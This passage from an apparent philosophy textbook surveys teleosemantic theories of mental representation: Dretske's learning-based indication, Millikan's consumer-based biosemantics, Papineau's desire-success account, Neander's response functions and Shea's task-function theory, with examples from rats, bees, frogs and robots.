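Suppose there is also a buzzer, which has nothing to do with the food, and another state, B, that indicates the buzzer. The light is on half the time, and the buzzer sounds half the time whether or not the light is on. The rat sometimes presses the bar by chance. If it presses during C, it always gets food. If it presses during B, it gets food only half the time, the same as when the buzzer is silent. Conditioning (learning through reward and punishment) therefore strengthens the connection from C to pressing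 but not the one from B. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited C as a cause of pressing because C indicated the light, and it would have recruited B if B had indicated the light instead.

C now has the function of indicating the light, because its indicating the light explains why it now causes pressing. C acquired this function through its history, as hearts acquired theirs through natural selection. If a sunbeam later triggers C, the rat presses the bar and gets nothing, and C has misrepresented the light as being on. Training also changes a neural network's connections according to results, but whether it recruits states in this sense depends on what the training responds to.

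This account deals better with Fodor's objection to the learning period, which was that a fox would have triggered D during the lessons too. Suppose that during training the rat pressed 100 times while in C, 90 times when the light was on and 10 times when a sunbeam had triggered C. Only the first 90 presses brought food. The other 10 weakened the connection between C and pressing, if they had any effect, so sunbeams don't help to explain why C causes pressing. This is a reason to say that C represents *the light is on* and not *the light is on or there is a sunbeam*. But the argument works only if such mistakes happened during training. If sunbeams never reached the box then, the rewards fit both contents equally well, and Fodor's objection still applies.

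Dretske originally held that a state indicates something only if the probability of that thing, given the state, is 1. In this example, the probability that the light was on, given C, was only 0.9. By this standard C never indicated the light during training, so learning can't have recruited C for indicating it. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) develops this problem into a dilemma. If indication requires a perfect correlation, a state's content can be whatever it correlated with perfectly during training, and the state can misrepresent only later, in a different environment. But animals make mistakes while they are learning, and the signs they rely on are rarely perfect.

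If indication doesn't require a perfect correlation, mistakes during training are no problem, but C then indicates too many things. C correlated equally well with the light, the current in the bulb's wire and the fact that pressing would produce food, and all three accompanied the reward every time. In Buckner's own example, a state that makes a bird peck might represent *housefly*, *fly*, *prey* or *small, dark, moving speck*. Conditioning is sensitive only to how well each of these correlates with the reward, and they all do to some degree. Stich also argues that indication and function together leave content undetermined.

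The dilemma is serious, although the weaker standard still leaves Dretske better off than he was in 1981. Rewards can rule out a sunbeam as what the state represents, which correlation alone could not do without further assumptions, but they can't distinguish between conditions that were always present together when the reward came.

### What moves the paw and what made the connection

Dretske also wanted to explain how a state's content can make a difference to what an animal does. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and metal, and the coin's monetary value has no effect. Similarly, C's electrical and chemical properties seem to be enough to move the rat's paw. If so, it is hard to see what C's content could explain.

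His answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which he illustrates in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, changing the volume.

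C is a triggering cause of the paw's movement. A physiologist who traced the signals from C to the muscles could explain this movement without mentioning the light. But to explain why C leads to pressing in this rat and not in an untrained one, she would have to mention that C indicated the light during training, when pressing in the light brought food. This fact about the past is a structuring cause.

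In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske therefore takes behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state causes a movement, not just the movement. Explaining the rat's behaviour means explaining why its inner state, C, causes pressing. Neuroscience and psychology can then both be right, because they explain different things.

The value of coins is also a structuring cause, in a way, because manufacturers design vending machines to accept coins that are worth something. But it affects the design only because the manufacturers know what coins are worth. The rat's training can work without anyone knowing what C indicates, so C's content can be original.

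Figdor (2003) reports in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* that many critics think Dretske answered the wrong question. Dretske explained why states of a certain type cause movements of a certain type. The critics wanted to know how the content of a particular state contributes to the particular movement that follows. If a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining, the belief's content should help explain why she takes it this morning, not only how she became the sort of person who takes umbrellas. Figdor thinks Dretske could explain this by extending his account of behaviour to the mental states themselves.

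A related difficulty is that the structuring cause lies in the past. Suppose the experimenters rewire the box after training so that C is no longer connected with the light. The rat still presses the bar when C occurs, but it does so because C used to indicate the light, not because of anything C indicates now.

It isn't clear that C's content explains the pressing either. C got its function by being recruited, so it didn't yet have that function while the training was making the connection. At that stage, only what C indicated could explain the connection. It would be circular to say that C came to cause pressing because of its content and that it has its content because it came to cause pressing. Lynne Rudder Baker accused the theory of circularity, and *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson 1996) defends Dretske against the charge.

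Dretske can avoid the circle by saying that C's past indication of the light explains both its content and its effect on behaviour. When we say that C represents the light, we are then saying why C causes pressing, just as we say what caused a patch of red skin when we call it sunburn. This makes content informative, but the content doesn't itself produce the behaviour. People who say that they acted on what they believed usually mean that the content of their belief helped produce the action.

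### Why Dretske counted learned states as beliefs

A belief normally affects what someone does only in combination with a desire. Similarly, the trained rat may see the light and ignore the bar if it has just eaten. C and hunger together cause the pressing, and food counts as a reward only because the rat is hungry. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, a belief has the function of indicating the conditions in which a certain behaviour will follow, given the right motivation, and the belief and the desire together are the agent's reasons for that behaviour.

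Dretske used a thermostat to illustrate how two such factors can work together. A thermostat turns on the heating only when its thermometer reads below the set temperature. The important difference between the thermostat, the bacterium and the rat is how the connections came about. An engineer connected the thermometer to the heating because she knew that it indicated the temperature. In the bacterium, natural selection connected the magnetosomes to swimming because of what the magnetosomes of earlier bacteria indicated. Only the rat has a state that controls its behaviour because of what that state indicated to the rat itself. Dretske therefore regarded what C indicates as a reason the rat has. Stich, describing the view, calls C a belief, "or at least a proto-belief".

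Learning also allows for beliefs about new things. People can have beliefs about traffic lights, although traffic lights had no influence on human evolution. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, describes this as a common objection to teleosemantics, one that Dretske discussed in 1986. A bacterium's biological needs might give its states content about oxygen, but Feser (2010) points out that it is not obvious how the same account would cover states that serve no biological need. Individual learning can explain at least some of these cases, because a safe crossing can be the reward that recruits a state to indicate traffic lights.

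### Perception without learning

The 1986 version of the theory makes learning necessary for any definite content, and therefore for misrepresentation. This is hard to accept. If an animal sees a chair across the room, its state seems to represent a solid object some distance away, whether or not the animal had to learn to see this way. Otherwise it would make no sense for the animal to walk over and jump on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, according to some psychologists, people are born with certain concepts as well as perceptual systems.

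Dretske appears to have dropped the general requirement by 1988, when he required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour. This is more plausible, because it allows a newborn animal to misperceive something even if it doesn't yet act for reasons. But learning was also his solution to the problem of distance. If innate perceptual states can have content without learning, he needs another explanation of why they represent a chair and not the light it reflects. That explanation would have to be something like Schulte's proposal or an appeal to how the animal uses the state.

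### Whether conditioning is enough for belief

It is also doubtful that conditioning alone can produce beliefs. Buckner notes that psychologists who study animals usually reserve talk of representations for behaviour that is more flexible and insightful than simple conditioned behaviour. He suggests that content might come in several tiers. The simple associative learning Dretske described would give a fairly basic tier, above innate responses. Learning in which an animal predicts what will happen and corrects its errors would give a higher one, and language might add another.

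*Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), the harshest criticism, argues that Dretske's functions don't produce the kind of aboutness characteristic of beliefs, and that appealing to learning doesn't even explain how misrepresentation is possible. The sunbeam example suggests that the second claim goes too far, at least for mistakes that had consequences during training. The first claim is harder to answer. The trained rat's state leads to one movement when the rat is hungry, but someone who believes that the light is on might switch it off, complain about the electricity bill or conclude that a friend is at home. She might do any of these for the first time, with no past reward for doing so.

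Longer pieces of behaviour raise a similar problem. *Content, intention, and explanation* distinguishes two ways in which actions can form a coherent series. In chaining, the environment helps keep the actions in order. When a rat presses a bar, food comes into view, the sight of food makes the rat approach, and being close to the food makes it eat. Dretske could explain each step by a separate episode of recruitment. But chaining can't explain every coherent series of actions. A woman who rings a locksmith, waits at home and then pays him is carrying out a plan, and she may never have done these things in that order before. Even if conditioning explains how each of her inner states came to influence her movements, it doesn't explain why those states work together to get the door open.

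## Content from how past uses succeeded

Dretske held that a state's content comes from what the state indicated when learning recruited it. Ruth Millikan starts instead with whatever uses the state. In her theory, set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and summarised in *Biosemantics* (1989), content depends on what had to be true of the world on the occasions when using such states succeeded. A state can then be about something it seldom accompanies, as long as the successes depended on that thing.

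### Producers and consumers

On Millikan's theory, every representation passes from a producer, which makes it, to a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver senses danger, it acts as a producer by slapping the water with its tail, and the beavers that dive for cover are consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer and consumer are mechanisms. A frog's visual system, for example, produces a signal, and the mechanism that flicks out its tongue consumes it. The theory requires that natural selection or learning shaped the two to work together. Brains may not divide neatly into producers and consumers, and Nicholas Shea's more recent theory doesn't require them to.

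The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to work out a signal's content on this theory. The first step is to find the consumer's historical function, which for the diving response is escaping from danger. The second is to look at the past occasions when consumers performed this function in the way that explains why they are still around. Millikan calls this the "Normal" way, capitalized because it need not be the usual way. The last step is to identify what the signals had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumers to succeed. Beavers that dived after a splash escaped because there was danger at that time and place, so that is what a splash represents.

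A single mapping rule covers a whole set of signals. Splashes differ only in when and where they occur, but the rule for the honeybee's waggle dance is richer. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and runs in a straight line while shaking her body. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, as seen from the hive, and she runs for longer when the nectar is farther away. Suppose, for simplicity, that each second of running corresponds to one kilometre. If she runs for two seconds at 10° to the right of vertical, bees that watch the dance will fly two kilometres in a direction 10° to the right of the sun.

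The watching bees are the consumers, and the function of their flight is to bring back nectar. In the past, such flights helped colonies survive when there was nectar where the bees landed. The dance therefore represents nectar two kilometres away, 10° to the right of the sun. The same rule gives content to a three-second run at 40°, even if no bee has danced exactly that way. If someone removes the nectar during the dance, the dance is false, although the dancer did nothing wrong and the other bees respond as they should.

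The bees' flights also depended on gravity and oxygen, which the dance surely doesn't represent. Several philosophers reply on Millikan's behalf that only conditions specific to the signal count. Oxygen is present whether or not a bee is dancing, but nectar isn't always in the place a particular dance indicates.

On this theory, the content of D, the inner state that dogs and occasionally foxes trigger, depends on how the animal uses it. Suppose that D makes the animal hide, and that dogs eat animals of its kind but foxes don't. Hiding saved its ancestors when a dog was near and achieved nothing when a fox was. D therefore represents dogs, and it is mistaken when a fox triggers it. If foxes had eaten the animal's ancestors too, hiding from them would also have succeeded, and D would represent something more like *predator*. The problem of distance also seems easier, because hiding protected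 the ancestors from dogs, not from the light that dogs reflect. Similarly, Dretske's bacterium makes a mistake when it follows a bar magnet to the surface, because swimming along the field lines helped its ancestors only when safe water lay that way.

### Signals that are usually wrong

Beavers are cautious, and a splash may often be a false alarm. Suppose that only 5 of every 100 splashes occur when there is danger, and that falling branches cause 60 of the others. Each dive uses one unit of a nearby beaver's energy, and a beaver that stays on the surface when there is danger loses 100 units on average. Diving at all 100 splashes uses 100 units and avoids a loss of 500, so selection favours beavers that dive. Splashes occur with falling branches much more often than with danger, but they represent danger, because only the dives made when there was danger explain why beavers still respond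 to splashes.

A theory on which a state represents whatever most probably accompanies it can't give this result. Dretske's theory can't either, if indication requires a probability of one. Millikan's theory requires only enough successes to have kept the consumer in existence, and these may be a tiny minority of cases. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan 1990) draws a comparison with sperm, whose tails are for reaching an egg even though hardly any sperm reach one.

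Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females, but also after pebbles, distant birds and midges. It turns onto a course that would intercept a female flying at the usual speed, rather than flying straight at its target. The size of the turn is the angle of the target's image on the retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180°. An image at 60° that moves at 100° per second gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the fly turns 130° the other way. The fly follows this rule quite reliably whatever it is chasing. But following it helped the fly's ancestors to reproduce only when the target was a female, so the rule is for catching females.

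Millikan also considers a rule that fits the past equally well but includes a pointless exception. Suppose no successful ancestor ever saw a female whose image crossed its retina clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. All the past successes then fit the rule "turn as described, but do nothing at those speeds". Millikan denies that hoverflies have the purpose of following this rule, because the exception doesn't help explain the successes. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of its lining, not its colour.

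This argument helps with Fodor's objection that training without foxes fits the content *dog or fox* as well as *dog*. If hiding succeeded because dogs were near, adding "or fox" explains nothing more. As Millikan admits, the argument assumes that some properties are natural and others are artificial combinations of them. It also leaves several natural candidates for the content, because the dogs the ancestors hid from were also predators and dangers, and each of these descriptions seems to explain why hiding succeeded.

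### Beliefs that satisfy desires

A beaver responds to a splash in one way, but a person who believes that there is food in the fridge might open it, lock it or tell a friend. David Papineau's theory, which he also began to publish in 1984, deals with this by starting from desires. A desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing. Natural selection or learning favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, because it produced this effect, which in the case of learning was a reward. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If a man wants food and goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make his trip succeed.

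But nobody acts on just one belief. The man also needs a belief about where the fridge is, and he will stay hungry if either belief is false. Papineau therefore applies his formula to whole sets of beliefs and compares sets that share a member. The belief about where the fridge is may combine with a belief about food on one occasion and a belief about medicine on another, and its content is what it contributes to the conditions for success on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem that comparing sets doesn't solve. Even if all the man's beliefs are true, he may fail because of something he has no beliefs about, such as a sudden lack of oxygen, and it is unclear how Papineau should change the formula to account for this.

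Some desires also seem to lack the right function. A desire for sunny weather can't bring about sunny weather, and nobody's ancestors benefited from wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that concepts get their content from their role in basic beliefs and desires, and that people then combine them in new ways. This is plausible for the phone, since people have useful desires about phones, trees and burying things. But the theory would then need a detailed account of how concepts get their content, because the content of the new desires would depend on it.

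Millikan and Papineau agree that content depends on what makes behaviour succeed, and they will often agree about particular human beliefs. They differ over what counts as success. For Papineau, a smoker's belief that there are cigarettes in the drawer is true if opening the drawer would get him what he wants, even if smoking harms him. Millikan must find a historical function for the mechanisms that use the belief, although one such function could be to satisfy whatever desires the person has. Papineau's approach is more natural for people, but it can't apply to animals without desires, and he used to doubt that such animals had states with definite contents. In his later paper *Teleosemantics* (2016), he extends the theory to them and concludes, like Millikan, that the truth condition of a monkey's alarm call depends on what its hearers do.

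### Food, flies and small dark moving things

A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. Usually this is a fly, and the frog swallows it, but the frog will also snap at a moving lead pellet. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the signal from the frog's visual system represents. The main candidates are *food*, *fly* and *small, dark, moving thing*.

Fodor used the example to argue that selection can't determine whether the content is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. He assumed, unrealistically, that all the flies around the frog are small, dark, moving things and that all the small, dark, moving things are flies, so a frog that snaps at one always snaps at the other. It is then equally true that selection favoured frogs for catching flies and for catching small, dark, moving things, so the frog's history fits both contents.

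Neander raised a different problem, which doesn't depend on this assumption. Suppose a new form of haemoglobin helps antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, where they find better grass and more of them survive. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all these effects, because each led to the next. Similarly, the frog's visual system responded to something small and dark, which led the frog to catch it, which fed the frog. The history of selection includes both the look of the fly and its food value, even if many small, dark, moving things aren't food.

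Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, argues that the frog's signal represents *small, dark, moving thing*. The argument relies on response functions, which are functions of doing one thing in response to another. In many animals, for example, a gland has the function of releasing the hormone melatonin when the light fades. On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of producing it in response to. The frog's eyes react to size, darkness and movement but can't react to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. So the signal represents only the visible features.

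Neander's theory needs an extra rule to deal with distance, since the frog's visual system responds to light as well as to small, dark, moving things. The rule selects the things because the system responds to light as a means of responding to them, and not the other way round. Price and Artiga question whether the rule fits the rest of the theory. One might argue in the same way that the system responds to small, dark, moving things as a means of responding to food. According to Martinez's review of *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander answers that the rule only chooses between candidates that have passed the first test. Light passes because it affects the frog's eyes, but nutritional value fails.

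Neander also argues from the science of vision. T5-2 cells in a toad's midbrain respond to moving shapes that look like worms, whether or not they are prey. To explain how toads recognise prey, a scientist has to describe how the visual system processes these shapes. Saying that the cells represent food doesn't explain how the toad picks out food by sight. According to Neander, people who say this usually have other purposes, such as making sense of the animal's behaviour in everyday terms.

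On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet sees it accurately and is unlucky that it isn't food. Frogs can still misrepresent things. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, which are not small, dark, moving things.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, a reply to Dennett, Millikan argues for *food* as the content on the grounds that the fly's being a black speck plays no direct part in how a flick of the tongue leads to the next generation of frogs. The fly's colour makes no difference once the frog has swallowed it. Millikan also denies that a state can represent only what can cause it. If a tortoise can represent that there is food in a certain direction, it represents a property it can't see.

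Other philosophers propose a combination of these contents or something in between. Nicholas Agar suggests *small, dark, moving food*, which includes all the properties that explain the selection. Martinez suggests something like *fly*, because it is the natural kind that explains why those properties go together. The table shows how the four proposals differ on when the frog makes a mistake. In the hypothetical moth case, something large and pale triggers the signal through a fault.

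| Proposed content | Defender | Moving pellet | Small dark beetle, edible | Large pale moth, edible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Millikan | Error | Accurate | Accurate |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Neander | Accurate | Accurate | Error |
| Small, dark, moving food | Agar | Error | Accurate | Error |
| Fly | Martinez | Error | Error | Error |

Neander's appeal to causes may not settle the matter as firmly as she hopes. Martinez observes that what counts as a cause varies with context, and that the 1959 frog study that inspired the philosophers' example refers to a system for detecting "an accessible bug". It can be correct to say that a frog responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Martinez also notes that if we consider what the toad's cells can distinguish, they carry at least as much information about the light reaching the eye as about the prey, so the problem of distance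 returns.

Neander makes a strong case about what scientists need when they explain vision. But the frog's signal is both the last step in seeing the fly and the first step in catching it, and her argument covers only its role in seeing. She limits her theory to sensory perception, so thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow can't cause, are not counterexamples. If a state that directs the tongue isn't purely sensory, the theory may not settle its content either.

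### Infected flies and red flags

Eating a fly didn't always help a frog survive, because some flies carried diseases and sometimes a crow was nearby. Neander, following Hall, objects that on this view the signal should represent *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, and so on, which would be absurdly specific. Her own theory avoids the problem because a frog's eyes don't respond to the absence of disease.

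Millikan replies that the signal could have such specific content only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that match it. That would require something reaching the frog's eyes to carry the information that a fly is healthy and that there is no crow, and nothing does. But a small moving image on the retina doesn't distinguish flies from pellets either. If it still carries information about food because most such images come from food, it also carries information about uninfected food, as long as most flies are healthy. Millikan needs to explain why the frog's inability to detect a difference matters for disease but not for pellets. The reply also gives the signal's producer a larger role in fixing content than her early statements of the theory suggest.

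Paul Pietroski makes a related objection with the story of the kimu, imaginary creatures that were once completely colour-blind. A mutation causes some of them to enter an enjoyable inner state when they see something red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's mind represents red. Pietroski finds this incredible, since a kimu might never have seen a snorf, might not recognise one right in front of it, and would walk up to a red flag planted among them.

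Millikan accepts that the kimu represent the absence of snorf, and insists that what a state represents is different from what causes it. Carolyn Price defends the same conclusion because she thinks it makes better sense of the behaviour. She argues that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. This is not a strong argument, since people climb hills just to see sunrises.

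The flag doesn't settle the question, however. If the state meant *no snorf this way*, a red flag would produce a false representation, and the kimu would still walk up to it. Their other behavior would be more informative. If they also listened for snorf and stopped climbing when the valley was safe, we would have some reason to say that they represented snorf. In Pietroski's story they do neither, and they would keep climbing if all the snorf died. Neander's theory, on which they represent red, seems right about this case. The objection is weaker for the frog, because frogs eat what they catch and its food value matters to them directly.

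### Functions for new states

A theory that ties content to past success has to explain how thoughts that nobody has had before can have content. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* lists this among the special challenges for such theories, since a new belief has no earlier beliefs of the same kind to give it a function. Millikan answers that a new state can derive its function from the mechanism that produces it.

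Millikan's early example is the chameleon, which has a mechanism with the function of matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on. If a chameleon sits on a surface with a pattern that no chameleon has ever encountered, its new skin pattern has the function of matching that surface. The pattern doesn't need a history of its own because the mechanism that produces it has one. *In Defense of Proper Functions* adds that such mechanisms sometimes have to work in bad conditions, and their products may then be unable to perform their derived functions.

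Learning works in the same way. If a rat falls ill within a few hours of eating something, it will avoid anything that tastes the same, but not new nesting material or places it explored before it became ill. So rats seem to have an inborn mechanism whose function is to make them avoid any taste that is followed by illness. Millikan imagines a rat that eats soap and becomes ill. It now has the purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if an infection made it ill and soap is harmless to rats.

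On Dretske's account, a trained rat's inner state gets its function from what that state itself has indicated, so the rat needs many rewards. Millikan requires only one meal, because the relevant successes are those of the learning mechanisms in the rat's ancestors. This is an advantage of Millikan's account, because people often learn what something is from a single encounter. Experience can also produce purposes that look unnatural. Millikan holds that a circus poodle rides a bicycle on purpose, because the mechanisms by which it learned to balance are the ones that helped its ancestors find ways to get food.

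Human concepts are harder to account for. Millikan takes up a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 could have meant *plus* by "+", but could also have meant *quus*, which gives the same results for those numbers and 5 in all other cases. Her past answers fit both, but 68 + 57 should be 125 if she meant *plus* and 5 if she meant *quus*. How she is disposed to answer doesn't settle which she meant either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add.

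Millikan treats *quus* like the hoverfly rule with the pointless exception. People have inborn mechanisms for forming concepts, and these mechanisms have their own history of success. Applied to ordinary lessons in arithmetic, they give "+" a function, and a wrong answer is a failure to fulfil it. But Millikan leaves it to psychologists to discover what these mechanisms are and how they work. We can work out what a chameleon's new pattern is for because we know what the mechanism that produces it does, whereas for "+" we know only that there should be some such explanation. Millikan has shown how a new concept could have a definite content, but not that "+" means *plus*.

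Her approach does explain how people with very different evidence can share a concept. Male houseflies catch females by following them, while male hoverflies do the same thing by intercepting them. People can likewise find out whether a liquid is an acid in many ways. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, relied on different sensations from other English speakers, but nobody concludes that she spoke a different language. If content depended on the sensations that prompt a word, it would be hard to explain how she could mean the same things as they did.

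### How definite a frog's content can be

Millikan thinks the content of the frog's signal is vague, because there is probably no principled way to choose between several explanations of why a flick of the tongue succeeds. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she rules out *black speck* but allows that the success might equally be due to a fly, to nutrition or to certain protein molecules. Other signals may be compromises between carrying two slightly different kinds of information, each useful for a different purpose, just as a peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates.

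Millikan differs here from Dennett, who holds that interpreting a creature's states always leaves some freedom, because an interpreter can attribute different beliefs to it by also attributing different desires. Millikan thinks any indeterminacy in functions is local. Uncertainty about the frog's signal doesn't spread to its other states, since natural selection doesn't work by inference and has no web of beliefs to reinterpret. She also warns against confusing a lack of evidence with a lack of fact, since something helped a certain ancestor survive even if nobody ever finds out what it was.

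Bergman (2021) defends a similar position. He argues that the indeterminacy in what the frog represents is mild, like ordinary vagueness, and that there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires. This indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers have disagreed about the frog for so long.

It seems reasonable to accept some vagueness between *fly* and *food*, because the frog treats all its prey the same way and nothing it does depends on the difference. The question of which one its signal means may have no exact answer, like the question of how many grains make a heap.

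The choice between *food* and *small, dark, moving thing* matters more, because it determines whether a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Dretske stopped treating the bacterium as a clear example of misrepresentation for this kind of reason. If the frog's history leaves both contents open, there is no fact about whether its signal is false when it snaps at a pellet. The signal may still be clearly false in other cases, such as when a damaged frog snaps at a pale, inedible hand.

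Kingsbury notes that some teleosemantic theories cover only very basic representations, while others are meant to cover all mental states, including beliefs and desires. A theory of all mental states can't leave content so indeterminate. A person can see a small, dark, moving thing and wonder whether it is a fly, or know that it is a fly and doubt that it is food. These are different thoughts, and one can be true when another is false, even if every small, dark, moving thing her ancestors met was a fly.

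## Content from relations a system exploits in its tasks

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) tries to explain only the unconscious representations that cognitive scientists describe, such as the ones that guide your hand to a cup. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, which he expects to need a different theory. This makes his task easier, because his theory of content doesn't have to explain how someone can see a fly and doubt that it is food.

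Like Millikan, Shea ties content to success. On his theory, a state's content comes from whichever of its relations to the world explains how the system succeeds at its tasks. He therefore needs an account of tasks that doesn't rely on anyone's intentions.

### Which outcomes count as tasks

For Shea, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly and some past process stabilised it. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to different inputs and in different relevant conditions. People reaching for a target still touch it when an experimenter secretly moves it while their eyes are moving. If they put on goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees, they miss at first but hit the target again after a series of attempts. A constantly shaking ball may also reach the bottom of a crater from many starting points, but reaching the bottom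 isn't one of its tasks because it isn't responding to anything.

A process stabilises an outcome if the outcome's past occurrences help explain why the system tends to produce it now. Shea recognises three such processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of an individual organism. All three apply to a mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. Finding food helped its ancestors reproduce, rewarded the bird for looking in the right places, and kept it alive to look again.

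Shea limits the survival condition to organisms. Otherwise, a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it would wrongly count as having the task of poisoning people. The restriction also means that a language model doesn't acquire a task just by staying in service because customers like it. Engineers can give a machine a task by designing it to produce some outcome, but any content that results is derived, since it depends on what they intended. An artificial network with original content would have to get its tasks from learning or from something like natural selection.

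### A looser tie to evolution

Millikan also thinks learning can confer functions, but she traces the function of what an animal learns back to the evolutionary function of its learning mechanism. Shea thinks this often gives too little detail, because the evolutionary function of conditioning is something very general, like picking up useful patterns, and doesn't settle what a particular learned response is for.

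He looks at the feedback instead. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, then making the parent smile is a task function of the clapping, whatever happened to the child's ancestors. Learning can even create tasks that evolution would have selected against. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres has a new task, although pressing the lever doesn't help it survive or reproduce.

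Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend Shea's theory for artificial networks because training changes language models in response to their outputs, even though the models did not evolve. The theory also doesn't require a separate mechanism that consumes each representation. Such a consumer would be hard to identify in a network where every layer feeds into later ones.

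Content that results from people's feedback need not be derived from the content of their thoughts. A parent who smiles at a child has a mind, but the child's learning depends only on the smile. People in experiments learn to press certain keys for points they can exchange for money, and Shea counts this as stabilisation without first explaining why money rewards them. Ratings from human judges could therefore give a network tasks of its own, as long as the ratings change how it responds.

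### How success picks out a relation

Shea illustrates the step from tasks to content with a simple robot that moves along a line. Suppose it recharges at a power point 10 metres from the start. One internal register, *r*, rises and falls with the robot's distance from the start. Another, *t*, is fixed at 10. The robot computes

δ = *t* − *r*

and drives forward if δ is positive, backward if δ is negative, and more slowly as δ approaches zero. At 4 metres, *r* is 4 and δ is 6, so the robot moves forward until it reaches the power point. It also gets there from other starting points, or after someone pushes it back. To add learning, Shea supposes that *t* changed at random until the robot happened to recharge, which fixed *t* at its current value. Reaching the power point is then a task function.

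The robot succeeds because *r* correlates with its distance from the start and δ with its distance from the power point, and these correlations give the two states their contents. If a fault makes *r* read 3 too high, *r* misrepresents the robot's position, which explains why the robot stops at 7 metres and fails to recharge.

The register *r* may also correlate with other things, such as brightness if the room gets brighter towards the power point. But brightness helps to explain the robot's success only because it correlates with distance. Shea therefore requires that the relation that gives a state its content explain success directly, which he calls "unmediated" explanation. His rough test is which correlation, if strengthened or weakened, would most change the system's chance of success. By this test, a state that makes an animal run from noises can represent predators even if it is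 usually a false alarm, like the beaver's splash.

Shea accepts that his theory doesn't always determine a single content. He thinks the contents are as definite as they need to be to explain what such simple systems do. This position is reasonable for a robot or a frog, but he can take it only because his theory doesn't cover beliefs.

### Place cells and routes

Correlation isn't the only relation that a system can exploit. If the dot for Cardiff is nearer to the dot for Swansea than to the dot for London, then the same is true of the cities. This is a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among one set of things mirror relations among another. If *f* maps each internal state to something in the world, a relation *V* among the states corresponds to a relation *H* in the world when, for every pair of states,

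*V*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *H*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

The two relations needn't be of the same kind. Shea's main example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular place. This alone gives only a set of correlations, which the rat could use one at a time, for instance to learn that pulling a lever in the top-right corner brings food. The cells' positions in the brain don't form a map either, because cells for neighbouring places needn't be next to each other.

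Place cells are more like a map because cells for nearby places tend to activate each other. When the rat is resting or about to set off, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken or is about to take. Shea suggests that the rat runs through possible sequences leading to food and follows the shortest. Choosing a five-step sequence over an eight-step one will save the rat a longer walk only if cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together. On this account, when one cell activates another, this represents that the two places are near each other.

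The proposal depends on how the rat chooses its route. In a later reply to critics, also called *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea accepts the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's point that a rat might store only a list of pairs of places it has travelled between. In that case, the links between cells might have helped to build the list, but they wouldn't themselves represent nearness. He also concedes that the evidence that these sequences guide navigation is not yet conclusive.

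If Shea is right, a state can represent something it has never correlated with. For example, a new place cell that became linked to the others would represent a location even if it had never fired there. Shea also imagines a repeating cycle of ten brain states that happens to match ten stages in a plant's life. If the brain came to use the cycle to work out how long each stage lasts, the states would represent those stages. History still matters in these cases because the content depends on the system having used the structure successfully.

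### Why mere correspondence is too cheap

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. We can put the calls in the same order, so that they correspond to the predators' heights. But the calls don't represent those heights, because no monkey compares one call with another to find out which predator is higher up.

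For any two collections of the same size, someone can pair off the members in any way and then define a relation in one to match any relation in the other. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. The British still needed the survey, so correspondence alone is not enough for content.

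Shea therefore adds that the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its states, and that the corresponding relation in the world must matter to its tasks. Someone using a map, for example, responds to the distances between dots and cares about the distances between the towns they stand for. A system is unlikely to meet either condition by accident, but even when it meets both, the correspondence gives its states content only if it explains the system's success at those tasks.

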